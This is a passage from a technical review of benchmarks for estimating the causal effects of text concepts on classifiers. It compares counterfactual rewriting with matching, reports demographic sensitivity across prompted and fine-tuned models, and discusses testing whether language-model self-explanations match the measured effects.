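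The results are similar when methods rank whole concepts by their average effects. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder puts 78 to 88 per cent of concept pairs in the right order, depending on the dataset, while ConceptSHAP gets only 33 to 45 per cent right. A method that scores well can still make important mistakes. For GPT-4o and job applications, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. Both rewriting and the best matching method found the first two, but neither put race in the top three, so an auditor using either method to look for racial bias could have missed it.

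### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Toker and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each benchmark treats as correct. Annotators and language models both change a text as little as possible, so a language model can do well on *CEBaB* by editing the way people do. In *LIBERTy*, the correct answer comes from a causal process that the rewriting model has never observed.

The success of T5, which learned from the annotators' edits, fits this explanation. But ChatGPT also did well without seeing them. In Gat and colleagues' graph for *CEBaB*, the concepts don't influence one another, so a small edit that changes only one of them is the right counterfactual. Imitating people therefore produces much the same text as estimating the effect correctly.

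Ignorance of the process is not the rewriting model's main problem, because if it were, the model would do worst where a change spreads to other concepts. Rewriting has its highest error, 0.67, and its lowest order agreement, 0.36, on the disease dataset. Five of the seven symptoms in that dataset influence no other concept, so for most changes the correct edit is to change one symptom and nothing else. Rewriting does better on job applications, where changing an applicant's race can change her education, her experience and several other concepts.

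For Llama 3.1 on the disease dataset, rewriting has an order agreement of 0.10, while guessing would give about 0.5. Its error is 0.78, while predicting no change would give about 0.54. Scores this bad suggest that many of the estimates pointed in the wrong direction. A fault in the prompts or in the processing of the results might explain this, but not knowing the causal process wouldn't. Someone should read a sample of these rewrites before drawing conclusions from the dataset.

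The comparison of prompts doesn't support the explanation either, because more causal information in the prompt did not reliably improve the estimates. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on job applications and used the one that names both the confounders to hold fixed and the mediators that may change. They call it the best, but in their results it has an error of 0.57 and an order agreement of 0.54, while a prompt called "Fix All" has a lower error of 0.54 and a higher order agreement of 0.58. Despite its name, the printed version of "Fix All" lists all the concepts and tells the model that some of them "may require adjustments".

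For GPT-4o on job applications, rewriting has a lower error (0.43) than every matching method, including the fine-tuned encoder (0.50) and Approx (0.58). Its order agreement is slightly lower than the encoder's, at 0.60 against 0.65. The benchmarks therefore disagree less for some classifiers than the averages suggest.

Matching may also do well because of its pool of candidates. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the measured counterfactuals and all the candidates from the same kinds of outlines and personas, while a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the rewrites. A match therefore has GPT-4o's style, but a rewrite may not, which would favor matching if the classifier reacts to that style. Toker and colleagues make a related point, attributing the consistency of matching to candidates that follow the underlying process. An archive of real restaurant reviews can offer the same advantage,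 since guests wrote both the review in question and its potential matches, but the advantage would shrink if the archive came from another website or period.

This can't be the whole explanation, because all the matching methods draw on the same pool and their results differ widely. Without the disease dataset, rewriting has an average error of about 0.50, and matching with either of the two general encoders has 0.51. A pool from the right process therefore gives no advantage on error unless the matching method is also sensitive to the similarities that matter. The general encoders still do better than rewriting on order agreement, with about 0.63 against 0.55.

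Averaging may account for part of that lead. Toker and colleagues average three matches for each estimate, but they don't mention averaging when they describe the rewriting method. On *CEBaB*, averaging lowered the error of every method, and it helped matching more than rewriting.

By definition, the measured effects in *LIBERTy* also include incidental changes in wording. In one published example, the only concept change is that a patient no longer reports slight weakness, but GPT-4o also rewrites several sentences about her job and her birdwatching. Choosing the most probable token makes the text repeatable, but a small change to the instructions can still alter wording throughout. An editor who removed only the weakness would do what most users want but would still be marked wrong if the classifier reacted to GPT-4o's other changes.

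The benchmarks also give different results for fine-tuned encoders. Matching with such an encoder was no better than picking a random review on *CEBaB*, but it was the best method on *LIBERTy*. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns which features matter for the task. Its advantage depends on the explained model, though. The encoder is a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, and its error is 0.16 when the explained model is also a DeBERTa network trained this way. The error rises to 0.27 for T5, 0.39 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the encoder gains little for GPT-4o, since matching on predicted concept probabilities has an error of 0.52. The average error of 0.34 is therefore lower than what one should expect when explaining a prompted model.

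A new experiment could separate these explanations. GPT-4o would write both the originals and the rewrites, another model would write a second pool of candidates from the same concept values, and both methods would average the same number of texts. If rewriting then performed as well as matching, the present ranking would reflect the set-up more than the methods.

### Prompted models and demographic concepts

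*LIBERTy* also lets us compare how strongly different classifiers react to the same concept changes. The table gives the sum of the absolute changes in class probabilities. The last row gives the corresponding effect on the label, which follows from the equations.

| Explained model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Applications: race | Applications: gender | Applications: age |
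|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Effect on the label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

With one exception, the prompted models react less than the fine-tuned ones. Toker and colleagues attribute this to deliberate adjustment after the initial training.

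A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned classifiers were trained on labels constructed to depend on race, gender and age, while the prompted models were never given those labels. The prompted models also react weakly to many other concepts. For job applications, GPT-4o's reaction is 0.25 for volunteering and 0.23 for certificates, close to its 0.21 for gender and well below its 0.42 for race. In the violence task, Llama's reaction is between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including the nurse's department and seniority. One would expect such uniform values if Llama were responding mostly to incidental changes in wording.

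The exception is GPT-4o's reaction to race in the violence task, which is the strongest of any model. The prompt for that task lists race among the factors "known to be linked" to violence, and the prompt for job applications also asks the model to use demographic information. The results may therefore not apply to an employer's prompt that omits such information or forbids its use. Testing the same model before and after its developers adjusted it would show more directly whether the adjustment reduced its sensitivity.

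Some concepts may also be missing from the texts. Human annotators could find or infer only 84.7 per cent of the intended concept values in the job applications, compared with 97.9 per cent in the interviews and all of them in the disease posts. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filtered out some sensitive details when it wrote the applications. Missing details would make the measured effects smaller for every classifier, so they don't explain the differences between classifiers.

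### Checking the reasons a model gives

A prompted model can also explain its own prediction, for example by writing that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience. These explanations are easy to get and usually sound reasonable, but they are only more text produced by the model. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) tests them by comparing the concepts cited in a language model's explanations with the measured effects of those concepts.

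For example, the effects measured for GPT-4o on job applications are 0.73 for work experience, 0.68 for education, 0.42 for race and 0.23 for certificates. Suppose its explanations mentioned experience in 90 per cent of cases, education in 85 per cent, certificates in 60 per cent and race in none. Ranking the factors by how often they are mentioned would correctly place experience first and education second, but it would put certificates above race, which has the larger effect. Readers could not detect this error from the explanations alone.

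Omitting race from the explanation isn't necessarily misleading, because the measured effects are total effects, which include the influence of race on education. If GPT-4o judged applicants only by their qualifications, an explanation that mentioned only education and experience would be accurate. Testing what the model used therefore requires measuring the direct effect of race.

The test also depends on the quality of the edited texts. If an edit changes the applicant's experience along with her race, a faithful explanation can look unfaithful. An explanation can also be unfaithful by citing a concept that has no effect. Detecting this requires measuring the effect of every concept it cites, including those nobody suspected of influencing the prediction.
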